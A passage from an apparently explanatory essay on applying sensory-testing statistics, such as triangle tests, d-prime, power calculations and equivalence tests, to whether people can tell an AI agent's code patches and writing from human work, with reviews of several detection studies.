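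Suppose a maintainer forms an impression of how careful each solution is, on a scale from 0 to 10. She puts the two engineers' solutions at 4 and 7, and the agent's at 8. If she has to name the most careful solution, she correctly picks the agent's. If she has to name the odd one out, she compares the distances between the three scores. The 7 and the 8 are closest together, so she wrongly picks the 4. Her impressions are the same in both cases, but she uses them less effectively when she answers the triangle question.

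### What d-prime measures

The standard model treats each impression as the average for that kind of source plus normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 1. D-prime is the gap between the two average impressions, so in theory it doesn't depend on the question judges are asked. In DTU's examples, a d-prime of 4 is an obvious difference, 1 is confusable and 0.2 is almost indistinguishable.

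Call the impressions of the two samples from the same kind of source $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the impression of the odd sample $y$. The evaluator finds the closest pair and picks the sample left over. She is right when $|x_1 - x_2|$ is smaller than both $|x_1 - y|$ and $|x_2 - y|$. Christensen gives the probability of this as

$$P_c = 2\int_0^\infty \left[\Phi\!\left(-z\sqrt{3} + d'\sqrt{2/3}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-z\sqrt{3} - d'\sqrt{2/3}\right)\right]\varphi(z)\,dz$$

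where $\varphi$ is the standard normal bell curve and $\Phi(a)$ is the area under it to the left of $a$. A formula that turns d-prime into a score like this is called a psychometric function. A computer can solve the integral easily. The function for a paired test is just $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$.

For the 720 answers above, the two functions for three samples give a d-prime of about 1.5 from the triangle test and 1.4 from the named-attribute test, so most of the discrepancy disappears. Frijters tested the idea with his scented strips by asking the same people to find the odd strip, the strongest and the weakest. At the highest concentration, they found the odd strip 56 to 59 percent of the time, and the strongest or weakest 72 to 78 percent of the time. D-prime rose with concentration at nearly the same rate under all three instructions. Frijters considered this strong confirmation, although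 with 18 people he couldn't have ruled out a modest discrepancy.

He also suggested that it would be better to ask which two samples are most similar, because perceptual noise often leads people to report that all three seem different. This question makes even more sense for patches, because the three patches in a triad really are all different.

A single d-prime can't describe every difference. ASTM (2020) limits its procedure to one attribute and equal noise in both kinds of sample. The agent that always writes ten comments breaks the equal-noise condition. Its 25 percent on two-human triads would give a d-prime of zero, while the near-perfect score on two-AI triads would give a very large one. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, handle several dimensions and unequal noise, and apply their method to colour.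 But colour has at most three dimensions, and nobody knows how many a patch has. For agents' work, d-prime is probably best used as a rough supplement to the separate scores on two-human and two-AI triads.

### How many judgments does a test need?

At a d-prime of 1, evaluators should be right about 42 percent of the time in a triangle test, 63 percent in a three-alternative test with a named attribute, and 76 percent in a paired test. The number of judgments needed for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level is approximately

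$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the chance rate and $p_1$ the expected score. For the triangle test, $p_0$ is 0.333 and $p_1$ is 0.418, which gives 198 judgments. The paired test needs 21.

| Format | Score at d-prime 1 | Judgments needed | Score at d-prime 0.3 | Judgments needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle test | 42% | 198 | 34% | about 20,000 |
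| Three-alternative test with a named attribute | 63% | 16 | 42% | 183 |
| Paired test | 76% | 21 | 58% | 217 |

Daniel Ennis compared the power of these formats in 1993, using the same kind of model. The gap between triangle and paired tests widens for small differences because a triangle test ignores direction. Its score is the same whether the agent's work seems slightly more careful than the engineers' or slightly less, so the score is lowest at a d-prime of zero and barely rises at first, while a paired test's score rises steadily from the start. When differences are small, halving d-prime means a paired test needs about four times as many judgments and a triangle test about sixteen times as many.

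The paired test needs few judgments only if evaluators know which way the difference goes. If half of them take heavy commenting as a sign of AI and the other half take it as a sign of a human, the average score is 50 percent, and collecting more judgments won't help. A triangle test needs ten times as many judgments at a d-prime of 1, but its evaluators don't have to know the direction of the difference.

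The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for small tests. For a triangle test at a d-prime of 0.9, Christensen gets 291 judgments from the approximation and 297 from the exact binomial calculation. Rounding 297 up to 300 lowers the power from 80.2 to 77.4 percent, because the threshold has to be a whole number and goes up by one somewhere between 297 and 300, which makes the test stricter. Power is always above 80 percent only from 318 judgments on. It's therefore worth running the exact calculation for the planned number of judgments.

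All of these figures also assume that d-prime stays the same when evaluators have more samples to read, which may not be true. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* compares the paired test with a test that uses four samples and a named attribute. In theory, the four-sample test has only a slight advantage, but in a large-scale experiment it was significantly more sensitive. With code, a test with more samples could easily do worse than theory predicts, since a maintainer may have forgotten the details of the first patch by the time she finishes the third. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the d-prime to plan for.

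### Portfolios make small differences visible

Suppose single patches give a d-prime of 0.3. Each evaluator now sees a portfolio of eleven patches from each source and adds up her impressions. The gap between the averages grows to 11 × 0.3 = 3.3. If the noise is independent from one patch to the next, it partly cancels out and grows only by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. The d-prime for the portfolio is therefore

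$$d'_{11} = \frac{11 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{11}} = 0.3\sqrt{11} \approx 1.0$$

Using eleven patches per sample instead of one raises the expected score in a triangle test from 34 to 42 percent and cuts the number of judgments needed from about 20,000 to about 200. Each judgment takes eleven times as much reading, but the total still falls from 60,000 patches to about 6,600. Larger samples don't reduce the total reading for the paired test, which is around 450 patches either way.

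Eleven patches is an optimistic estimate for real engineers. A patch looks human or artificial partly because of its author's personal style, and an engineer's style is the same in all eleven patches, so it doesn't cancel out. If style accounts for a tenth of the noise variance, the portfolio's d-prime is about 0.7, and no portfolio, however large, will reach 1. The evaluator also has to combine all eleven impressions without forgetting any, which people probably don't do very well.

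The experimenter must fix the portfolio size in advance, because it can determine the result. With 200 judgments, the same agent would almost certainly produce a null result if judges saw single patches, but would have about an 80 percent chance of being told apart from humans if they saw ideal portfolios of eleven. An experimenter free to change the size could favour a pass by showing one patch at a time, or a fail by adding patches.

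### When answers aren't independent

The binomial test assumes that judgments are independent, meaning that one right answer doesn't make another more likely. This is reasonable if 200 people each judge a different triad. But good maintainers are scarce, so in a real test each of them will judge many triads, and several people will judge each triad.

Reusing the same triad is the more dangerous of the two. Suppose an agent's solutions vary in exactly the same way as engineers' solutions, so there is no difference to find. In a triad of two human solutions and one from the agent, one solution may still stand out, perhaps because it's the only one without error handling. A third of the time, that solution will be the agent's by chance.

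Suppose 20 maintainers judge each of ten such triads, and they all pick the solution that stands out. Each triad yields either 20 correct answers or none. The binomial threshold for 200 judgments is 79 correct answers, so it is passed if the agent's solution stands out in at least four triads, which gives 80 or more. The probability of that is 44 percent, so the binomial test would show a difference in 44 percent of such experiments, instead of the intended maximum of 5 percent.

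Real maintainers won't agree that completely. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about the same triad and $m$ is the number of answers per triad, the variance of the total count is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what the binomial distribution predicts. With 20 answers per triad and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times the binomial prediction. The 200 judgments then carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the false alarm rate is roughly 15 percent.

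Food testers have less reason to worry about this, because two glasses from the same keg are nearly identical, and if the beers don't differ, tasters have nothing to agree on. Christensen says the binomial test is still safe for detecting a difference when tasters vary in skill, because if the products are the same, everyone is guessing. He adds that it may not be safe for tests that try to show similarity. With patches, however, evaluators can agree about something that has nothing to do with AI.

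Repeated judgments by one maintainer cause a different problem. Suppose ten maintainers judge 20 triads each. Nine of them guess and get about 60 of their 180 answers right, while the tenth, who uses the agent's model every day, gets all 20. The total is again 80 out of 200, which is significant. This time the result isn't a false alarm, because one maintainer can tell the agent's work from human work. But it doesn't show that maintainers in general can, and a new group of ten might not include anyone like her.

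### Modelling evaluators and items

The usual remedy in food research is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that evaluators' probabilities of a correct answer vary according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Christensen and Brockhoff (2023), in *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, the manual for the sensR software, describe the model with two numbers, an average and a spread. If the spread is near zero, evaluators are all about equally good and the ordinary binomial test is fine. If it's near one, almost everyone is either always right or always wrong. Bi and Ennis (1999), in *The power of sensory discrimination methods*, used the model to study the power of tests with repeated judgments.

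The software also has a version that corrects for chance, in which $P_d$ varies instead of the share correct, so no expected score can be below one third. That limit makes sense for tasters but not for triads of patches, because everyone may get a triad wrong when an engineer's solution is the one that stands out. The uncorrected version is therefore the right one for answers grouped by triad.

A bigger limitation is that the beta-binomial model handles one kind of grouping at a time. Its data have one row for each evaluator, or one for each triad, but a test of agents' work needs both. Crossed random effects provide this. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that maintainer $i$ is right about triad $j$, the model is

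$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

where $u_i$ is positive for a perceptive maintainer and $v_j$ is positive for an easy triad. Both vary randomly around zero, and the software estimates how much. The effects are crossed because each maintainer judges many triads and each triad goes to many maintainers.

The number $\beta$ describes a typical maintainer looking at a typical triad, not the average score. In the example with ten triads, a typical triad yields no correct answers, although the average is one third. To compare the result with the chance rate, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over all the maintainers and triads in the model.

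The 40-issue protocol also allows a test that needs no model. Each issue has four solutions, E1 and E2 by engineers and R1 and R2 by the agent. Picking the odd one out of any three is a vote for one of the three ways to pair up all four. If a maintainer sees E1, E2 and R1 and picks R1, she pairs E1 with E2, which leaves R1 with R2. If she picks E2, she pairs E1 with R1.

Each issue therefore receives twelve votes, spread over three pairings, only one of which is right. If the source makes no difference to the solutions, each pairing is equally likely to be the right one. A computer can choose a "right" pairing at random for every issue, count the votes for those pairings, and repeat this 10,000 times. If the real count is higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones, it is significant. The maintainers' votes stay the same throughout, so it doesn't matter how strongly they agree or how often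 each of them voted.

The protocol yields 240 judgments of two-human triads. If these were independent, the test would have 80 percent power at a d-prime of about 0.95. If instead judgments about the same issue have a correlation of 0.1 and judgments by the same maintainer have a correlation of 0.02, then with six judgments per issue and 20 per maintainer, the variance is 1 + 5 × 0.1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.88 times as large. The 240 judgments are then equivalent to about 128 independent ones, and 80 percent power requires a d-prime of about 1.1.

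Hiring more maintainers to judge the same issues has limited value. If judgments of the same issue have a correlation of 0.1, one issue can never provide more information than ten independent judgments, however many maintainers judge it. If the research group has money left over, it will usually learn more by adding issues.

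## What does it show if evaluators cannot find the odd one?

Suppose 30 maintainers each judge one two-human triad, and 11 of them pick the agent's solution. Guessing would give about ten correct answers, so this is a null result. It supports only the claim that these maintainers, with these samples and this much time, didn't detect a difference of a stated size. It doesn't show that the agent's work is indistinguishable from the engineers'. The claim has to include a size because no test can rule out every difference, however small.

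A triangle test can miss a real difference because there are too few judgments, or because the evaluators are careless or inexperienced. It can also miss one because the engineers' solutions vary so much that the agent's don't stand out, or because the difference is too subtle for any one person to detect and appears only in many people's pooled answers.

### Too few judgments

The best estimate from 11 correct answers out of 30 is a $P_d$ (the proportion of true detections) of 5 percent. To find out how much larger it could be, we can calculate an upper bound on the share of correct answers:

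$$0.367 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.367 \times 0.633}{30}} = 0.511$$

The 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95 percent bound, meaning that about 95 percent of bounds calculated this way will be at or above the true value. A score of 51.1 percent corresponds to a $P_d$ of about 27 percent. So the maintainers may have perceived a difference in more than a quarter of their judgments, even though their score was close to guessing. With 40 correct out of 120, the bound falls to about 11 percent. (This formula is approximate. An exact binomial calculation gives 30 and 12 percent.)

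The bounds look worse when expressed as d-primes. The table below converts $P_d$ to d-prime using ASTM's method and gives the score the same d-prime would produce in a paired test if evaluators knew the direction of the difference.

| Correct answers in the triangle test | Estimated $P_d$ | Upper bound on $P_d$ | D-prime at the bound | Paired-test score at that d-prime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
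| 11 of 30 | 5% | 27% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 40 of 120 | 0% | 11% | 0.9 | 74% |
| 160 of 480 | 0% | 5% | 0.6 | 67% |

If 30 maintainers produce a null result in a triangle test, the same people could still be able to tell the agent's work from the engineer's 86 percent of the time in a paired comparison. Even with a null result from 480 judgments, that figure could be as high as 67 percent.

An equivalence test turns the bound into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the experimenter decides in advance that a $P_d$ of 25 percent or more, which means a score of 50 percent or more, would be too large. If the true score were 50 percent, 30 maintainers would give 11 or fewer correct answers about 10 percent of the time, so a result of 11 doesn't rule out that score at the 5 percent level, though a result of 10 just does. But 30 people who are all guessing get 10 or fewer right only 58 percent of the time,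 so even if there were no difference, this test would fail to show equivalence in about four out of ten experiments.

This is why it takes more people to show similarity than to show a difference. ASTM says that testers often use 18 to 36 assessors to look for a difference, but need 42 to 78 to show similarity with comparable sensitivity. With both risks of error at 5 percent, its table lists 147 assessors for a limit of 20 percent and 572 for a stricter limit of 10 percent.

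The same data can also fail both kinds of test. A second teaching script from DTU gives an example with 40 correct answers out of 100. That isn't enough to show a difference, or to show similarity with a limit of 20 percent, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. With a limit of 25 percent, the same 40 answers do show similarity. An experimenter who chose the limit after seeing the data could therefore choose the conclusion. In another of the script's examples, 80 correct answers out of 200 pass both tests, which is possible because a difference can be real and still be smaller than the limit.

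ASTM's guideline calls a $P_d$ below 25 percent small, but it was written for products like biscuits and beer, and nobody has an equivalent for agents' work. The largest acceptable $P_d$ should probably depend on the claim. A company that wants to know whether its own maintainers would notice an occasional agent patch might tolerate 20 percent. Someone who claims the agent's work could pass as human anywhere should have to rule out much smaller values.

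These bounds also assume that the judgments are independent. In the 40-issue protocol, twelve maintainers give 240 judgments of two-human triads. If exactly 80 are correct, the simple formula gives an upper bound of 7.5 percent. Under the correlations assumed earlier, the 240 judgments are equivalent to about 128 independent ones, which raises the bound to about 10 percent. Ignoring the correlations would make the agent look more human than the data justify.

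### Inattentive or inexperienced evaluators

An evaluator who doesn't read the samples will produce a null result even if the samples differ. Suppose maintainers would detect the agent's work in 30 percent of triads if they read carefully, but they read only half the triads carefully and guess on the rest. The measured $P_d$ will then be 15 percent. Collecting more judgments will make this estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 30 percent.

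Control triads with an obvious difference help to estimate the effect of inattention. The 40-issue protocol includes four of them, so twelve maintainers give 48 control judgments. If they get 47 right, inattention can't explain much. If they get only 40 right, or 83 percent, they were apparently paying attention about 75 percent of the time, after correcting for lucky guesses. Dividing the upper bound of 10 percent by 0.75 raises it to nearly 14 percent. This correction is better used as a warning than as a precise adjustment, because it assumes that people read the ordinary triads as carefully as the controls, and 48 judgments give only a rough estimate.

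Passing the controls shows that a maintainer was paying attention and understood the task, but not that she can recognise subtle differences between patches. To test this, the experimenter could add harder controls in which the difference is known but not obvious, such as an engineer's solution with a small planted bug, or a solution by an older model. If the maintainers pick out the older model's work half the time and the new model's work a third of the time, the null result for the new model is much more informative, because the same people detected a comparable difference under the same conditions. If they can't pick out either, the test may not be sensitive enough to support any conclusion about the new model.

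ASTM notes that training assessors with examples of a particular taint makes them better at finding it, but may distract them from other differences. Maintainers who study twenty agent patches beforehand might similarly learn to look for long comments and overlook unusual error handling.

The right choice of evaluators also depends on whom the claim is about. ASTM suggests using assessors of unknown sensitivity to predict how ordinary consumers would react, and assessors with proven acuity to protect product quality. A null result from ordinary developers is good evidence that ordinary developers won't notice a difference, but a project's most experienced reviewer still might.

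### When human work varies more than AI work

Engineers' work can vary so much that even careful evaluators making many judgments do no better than chance at picking out the agent's work, although it is very different from human work as a whole.

This calculation is illustrative and not based on data. Suppose that solutions differ on a single scale, such as how cautious the code is. Engineers' solutions follow a normal distribution, every agent solution sits exactly at the engineers' average, and the evaluator sees without error where each solution falls. As before, she finds the two most similar solutions and picks the third.

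As in the earlier example with comment counts, the agent's solution falls between the engineers' in half of the two-human triads, and the evaluator never picks it in those cases. When both engineers are on the same side of the average, she picks the agent's solution only if the more distant engineer is less than twice as far from the average as the nearer one, which happens 41 percent of the time. She therefore picks the agent's solution in about 20 percent of two-human triads, well below the chance rate of 33 percent. (The comment counts gave 25 percent because they were spread evenly instead of following a bell curve.) In a two-AI triad, the two agent solutions are identical, so she always picks the engineer's.

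The agent's solutions don't have to be identical for this to happen. If they vary around the same average with a standard deviation $s$ times that of the engineers', the share of correct answers in two-human triads is

$$P_c = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{1 + 2s^2}}\right)$$

For two-AI triads, $s$ is replaced by $1/s$.

| Spread of the agent's work relative to the engineers' | Correct in two-human triads | Correct in two-AI triads | Average |
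| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| One quarter | 22% | 69% | 45% |
| One half | 25% | 50% | 37% |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With half the spread, the average of 37 percent is so close to guessing that a test of ordinary size would probably miss the difference. A much smaller test would detect it from the separate scores of 25 and 50 percent.

The result can be even more misleading if the agent's average differs from the engineers'. Suppose all the agent's solutions sit at one point about 0.9 standard deviations above the human average, so that each is more cautious than about four out of five engineers' solutions. The score on two-human triads is then about a third, the same as guessing, because the effects of the agent's unusual uniformity and unusual caution cancel out. The overall score on these triads would not reveal this however many judgments were collected,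 but two-AI triads would reveal it immediately.

A score clearly below chance is therefore evidence of a difference, although the usual analysis discards it. Compusense's *Equivalence Tests and Non inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications* (2018), slides hosted by a maker of sensory-testing software, gives the convention of counting a score below the guessing rate as a $P_d$ of zero. This is sensible for beer, where only bad luck should push the score below a third. For the perfectly uniform agent, it would turn a score of 20 percent into "no detections", and the agent would easily pass an equivalence test. A two-sided test would fix this by counting surprisingly low scores, as well as surprisingly high ones, as evidence of a difference. About 100 independent judgments would be enough to distinguish 20 percent from 33 percent with 80 percent power.

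A low score in a triangle test points to how the samples are spread, whereas a low score in a paired test points to mislabelling. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators in a paired test who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 mistook the model for the human 73 percent of the time, a score of only 27 percent.

### Measuring the variation directly

Aust and colleagues introduced the degree-of-difference test in 1985 for foods that vary from batch to batch, such as pizza and chilli sausage. In *Degree of difference testing* (Pecore, Stoer and colleagues, 2006), assessors compare a reference batch of the usual product with itself, with a second batch of the usual product, and with the new product. Comparing the reference with itself shows how much difference people report when there isn't any, and comparing it with the second batch shows how much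 the usual product varies. To count as different, the new product has to differ from the reference by more than the second batch does.

For agents' work, maintainers could rate how different two solutions are from 0 to 10, for pairs by two engineers, pairs by an engineer and the agent, and pairs by the agent alone. In the one-scale model, the average distances, measured in human standard deviations, would be:

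| Agent's solutions | Two engineers | Engineer and agent | Two by the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at the human average | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All 0.9 above the human average | 1.13 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Same average and spread as the engineers' | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

In the first row, an agent's solution is typically closer to an engineer's than another engineer's would be. In the second row, comparing only the first two columns would suggest almost no difference, so the pairs of agent solutions are essential. The drawback is that people have to put a number on each difference, and one maintainer's 4 may be another's 7. Each maintainer should therefore rate all three kinds of pair, so that the experimenter can compare ratings made by the same person.

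### How uniform is AI work?

How much this matters depends on how much less agents' work varies than people's. The best-known evidence is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. It measured the similarity of the answers, with 1 as the maximum, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 79 percent of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a social media page about success.

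A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but such answers don't share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

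The critics accept that models repeat themselves. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

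In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of language models. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for essays. Each essay added to a collection contributes less variety than the one before, and the decline is faster when models write the essays. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that ideas from different models leaned heavily toward digital technology.

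These studies make it likely that models' writing varies less than people's when there are many good answers. They don't show how much less, and none of them measured patches to a large repository. A bug with only one sensible fix leaves engineers little room to differ, so the gap there may be small. An experimenter can estimate the gap from the test results. For example, scores near 25 percent on two-human triads and 50 percent on two-AI triads would fit an agent whose patches have about half the spread of the engineers' patches.

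The agent's instructions affect the spread too. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request in five ways, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the measured variety of the texts. Among answers that their labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to 34 or 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. But the number of different ideas didn't increase significantly.

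### A signal that one person can't see

Sometimes people's answers contain information, but too little for any one person's answers to demonstrate it. The game-theory experiment by Golub and colleagues is the most direct attempt to show this for AI work. It used single items, with a chance rate of one half. Each of the 67 evaluators (35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates) classified 40 problems drawn at random from 90 written by professors and 90 written by GPT-5. Only some evaluators saw the solutions.

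Individual scores averaged 50.9 percent and ranged from 30 to 70 percent, about what 67 people would produce by guessing. When the researchers tested each person's score separately, three of the 67 were significantly better than chance, about the number expected from luck alone. PhD students did no better than undergraduates, and people's predictions of their own accuracy were not clearly related to their actual accuracy.

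The researchers then pooled the answers and ran the same kind of test as for the pairings in the 40-issue protocol, this time shuffling the labels "professor" and "GPT-5" among the problems. The $p$-value is essentially the share of these random labellings that fit the answers at least as well as the true labelling.

| GPT-5's prompt | Solutions shown | Judgments | Correct | $p$-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
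| Long | Yes | 1,000 | 51.9% | 0.105 |
| Short | Yes | 760 | 50.3% | 0.488 |
| Long | No | 920 | 50.3% | 0.404 |
| Both prompts | Yes | 1,760 | 51.2% | 0.002 |
| All groups | | 2,680 | 50.9% | 0.014 |

From the pooled result of 0.014, Golub and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's problems are indistinguishable to an individual but different in aggregate.

Oddly, the table shows that adding the short-prompt group to the long-prompt group lowers the $p$-value from 0.105 to 0.002, even though the short-prompt group is almost exactly at chance and none of the three groups is significant alone. The likely explanation is the benchmark, because the random labellings gave an average accuracy of 48.8 percent, not 50. The paper counts 450 problems, of which 180 seem to be the professors' (90 with solutions and 90 without), so only 40 percent of the randomly assigned labels would be "professor". Evaluators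 answered "human" about 56 percent of the time. Someone who does that will match such labels 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 48.8 percent of the time, which is the reported figure.

But about half the problems each evaluator saw were by professors, so a guesser should have been right about 50 percent of the time. Compared with that rate, getting 50.9 percent of 2,680 answers right gives a one-sided $p$-value of about 0.18. If this reading of the paper is correct, the pooled answers alone don't show a difference.

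The evidence is stronger for answers given with some confidence. Among evaluators who saw solutions and reported medium or high confidence, 53.4 percent of 920 answers were correct. The paper's table gives a $p$-value of 0.0006, while its conclusion gives 0.012 for what appears to be the same test. A simple comparison with 50 percent gives about 0.02. This result is suggestive, but it comes from one of several subsets the researchers examined.

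Golub and colleagues argue that the difference shows in the solutions. Without solutions, even the more confident answers were right exactly 50 percent of the time. They think GPT-5 imitates the surface of an exam problem very well, and that the difference appears only when someone works through what the problem requires. This is plausible, but the gap between 53.4 and 50 percent is small enough to be chance. The statistical classifier described earlier is stronger evidence, because its success on unseen problems shows that the two sets were different. Its most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem, which the evaluators may have overlooked or given too little weight.

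The AI and human work in the experiment differed in a way that individual evaluators missed, but the classifier is stronger evidence of this than their pooled answers. The researchers caution that the classifier learned tells specific to these prompts, which a different prompt could probably remove.

### How much pooling it takes

Pooling answers helps reveal a small, consistent edge because random errors gradually cancel out in the average. If people are right with probability $1/2 + e$, where $e$ is small, the random error in the average of $n$ answers is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The edge becomes detectable once it is a few times larger than this error, so the number of answers needed is on the order of $1/e^2$. For 80 percent power in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, it's about $1.5/e^2$. This is also why ASTM requires nearly four times as many assessors when the limit on $P_d$ is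 halved.

An accuracy of 55 percent therefore takes about 620 answers to detect, and 50.9 percent takes about 19,000. An evaluator with 40 answers has a good chance of a significant result only if her true accuracy is around 70 percent. The finding that no individual could tell the difference thus partly reflects how few problems each one saw. Golub and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence became stronger when they dropped the low-confidence answers. That would make sense if people noticed a real difference on some problems and were guessing on the rest.

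Pooling can also work without evaluators. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether companies that sell access to a language model are running the original version. The test collects texts from the original model and from the company, then checks whether texts from the same source are more similar to each other than to texts from the other source. This is the same comparison as in the degree-of-difference test, except that a program compares the texts character by character or word fragment by word fragment, instead of a person rating them.

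Gao and colleagues tried the test on copies of models that had been altered in ways a reader would rarely notice, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It could tell most pairs of different models apart every time. Of 31 commercial services, it found that 11 differed from the original model.

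If software can distinguish two slightly different copies of one model from a few hundred short texts, it can almost certainly distinguish an agent from a group of engineers, given enough of their work. A claim that the two are identical in every respect will therefore almost always be false. This is another reason to state a limit, and to say whether it applies to one maintainer looking at one patch or to a project that receives thousands of them. Golub and colleagues describe a professor who uses a model to write an exam. No student could tell that a model wrote it, but a whole class taught with such problems might get less practice in the long chains of reasoning that professors' own problems seem to require.

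## How well can people tell AI work from human work today?

Ordinary readers usually do only slightly better than chance at identifying short samples of recent AI work, and in some experiments they are reliably wrong. People who often use language models for writing have done far better. None of the studies described here is a triangle test, and none covers work that takes an agent or an engineer several days, but they can give a rough idea of how large the perceived differences are and what affects their size.

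### Five minutes of conversation

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games of a paired test, played by UC San Diego undergraduates and people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator spent five minutes chatting by text with a person and a model at the same time, then said which one was human. Some models had a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular human character with a particular way of writing.

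| Model | Persona prompt | Taken for the human | Interrogators right | Size of d-prime | Expected triangle score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 27% | 0.9 | 40% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 44% | 0.2 | 34% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | 62% | 0.4 | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 64% | 0.5 | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 77% | 1.0 | 43% |
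| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 79% | 1.1 | 44% |

The last two columns aren't from the study. They convert its percentages using the standard noise model, ignoring the direction of the difference.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, which easily passes Turing's test. An indistinguishable model would get 50 percent, so the interrogators noticed a difference but misjudged which one was human. GPT-4.5's rate is almost as far above 50 percent as ELIZA's is below it. Evaluators who read three finished conversations and looked for the odd one should therefore do almost as well with GPT-4.5 as with ELIZA. Of the six systems, LLaMa with a persona comes closest to being indistinguishable.

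The journal PNAS published the study in 2026. According to UC San Diego, nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments, including a replication with 15-minute conversations. Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing how much they knew. In a triangle test of ordinary work, the agent would have no reason to make such mistakes.

### Meeting transcripts and slides

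*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested synthetic transcripts of workplace meetings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the drafts, and Claude Opus 4.7 revised each one up to five times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro compared it with a real transcript and tried to identify the synthetic one. In a paired test, 24 annotators saw a real excerpt and a synthetic one, each 150 to 300 words long, and tried to pick the synthetic one. They were right in 213 of 378 cases, or 56.3 percent. With unrevised transcripts by Claude Haiku, a smaller model, they were right in 43 of 54 cases, or 79.6 percent.

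Porada and colleagues point out that 56.3 percent is significantly above half ($p = 0.016$), and they don't claim that their transcripts are indistinguishable from real ones. The $p$-value calculation treats the answers as independent, although each annotator gave about 16 of them. The paper presents the 23-point gap between the two scores as evidence that the revisions worked. It probably is, but the two sets of transcripts came from different models, so the revisions may not explain the whole gap.

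A score of 56.3 percent on the paired test corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.2. In a triangle test with the same excerpts, the expected score would be 33.8 percent. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take more than 60,000 judgments, whereas the paired test detected it with 378. A triangle test of any practical size would almost certainly miss it.

*SlideForge* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent of the same name that turns existing slides into editable components and can then restyle them. Eight participants saw one slide at a time and said whether a person or an AI had made it. They called 23.6 percent of the original human slides AI-made, compared with 10.7 percent of SlideForge's slides and 77.4 percent of those by Claude Code, a general coding agent running on Opus 4.7.

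People suspected Claude Code's slides far more often than the 23.6 percent baseline, giving a d-prime of 1.47. They suspected SlideForge's slides less often than the originals, giving a d-prime of −0.52, but in such a small study the difference wasn't significant ($p$ = 0.18). Zheng and colleagues treat a negative d-prime as no evidence that people can detect the agent's work. That is reasonable if the only concern is whether slides look artificial, but people can also distinguish slides that look unusually human. If the −0.52 were accurate, a triangle test should give about 36 percent correct answers.

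The more important limitation is that SlideForge rebuilt slides from human conference presentations. People had already decided what each slide said and where everything went, and the agent had to reproduce the slide cleanly. The result doesn't apply to slides that an agent designs from scratch.

### Three stories for 68 translators

The study closest to a triangle test is Farrell's *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026). In December 2024, he gave professional translators in Milan three complete short stories in Italian, printed on paper. ChatGPT-4o had written two of them and the novelist Alberto Moravia had written the third in 1954, so this was a two-AI triad. The translators rated each story from 0 (human) to 10 (machine) instead of picking the odd one out, and Farrell told them that anywhere from none to all three could be machine-written.

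Of the 68 translators who rated all three stories, 11 identified all of them correctly by a clear margin. Another nine rated Moravia's story as machine-written and both ChatGPT stories as human. All 20 would be correct in a triangle test, because each separated Moravia's story from the other two.

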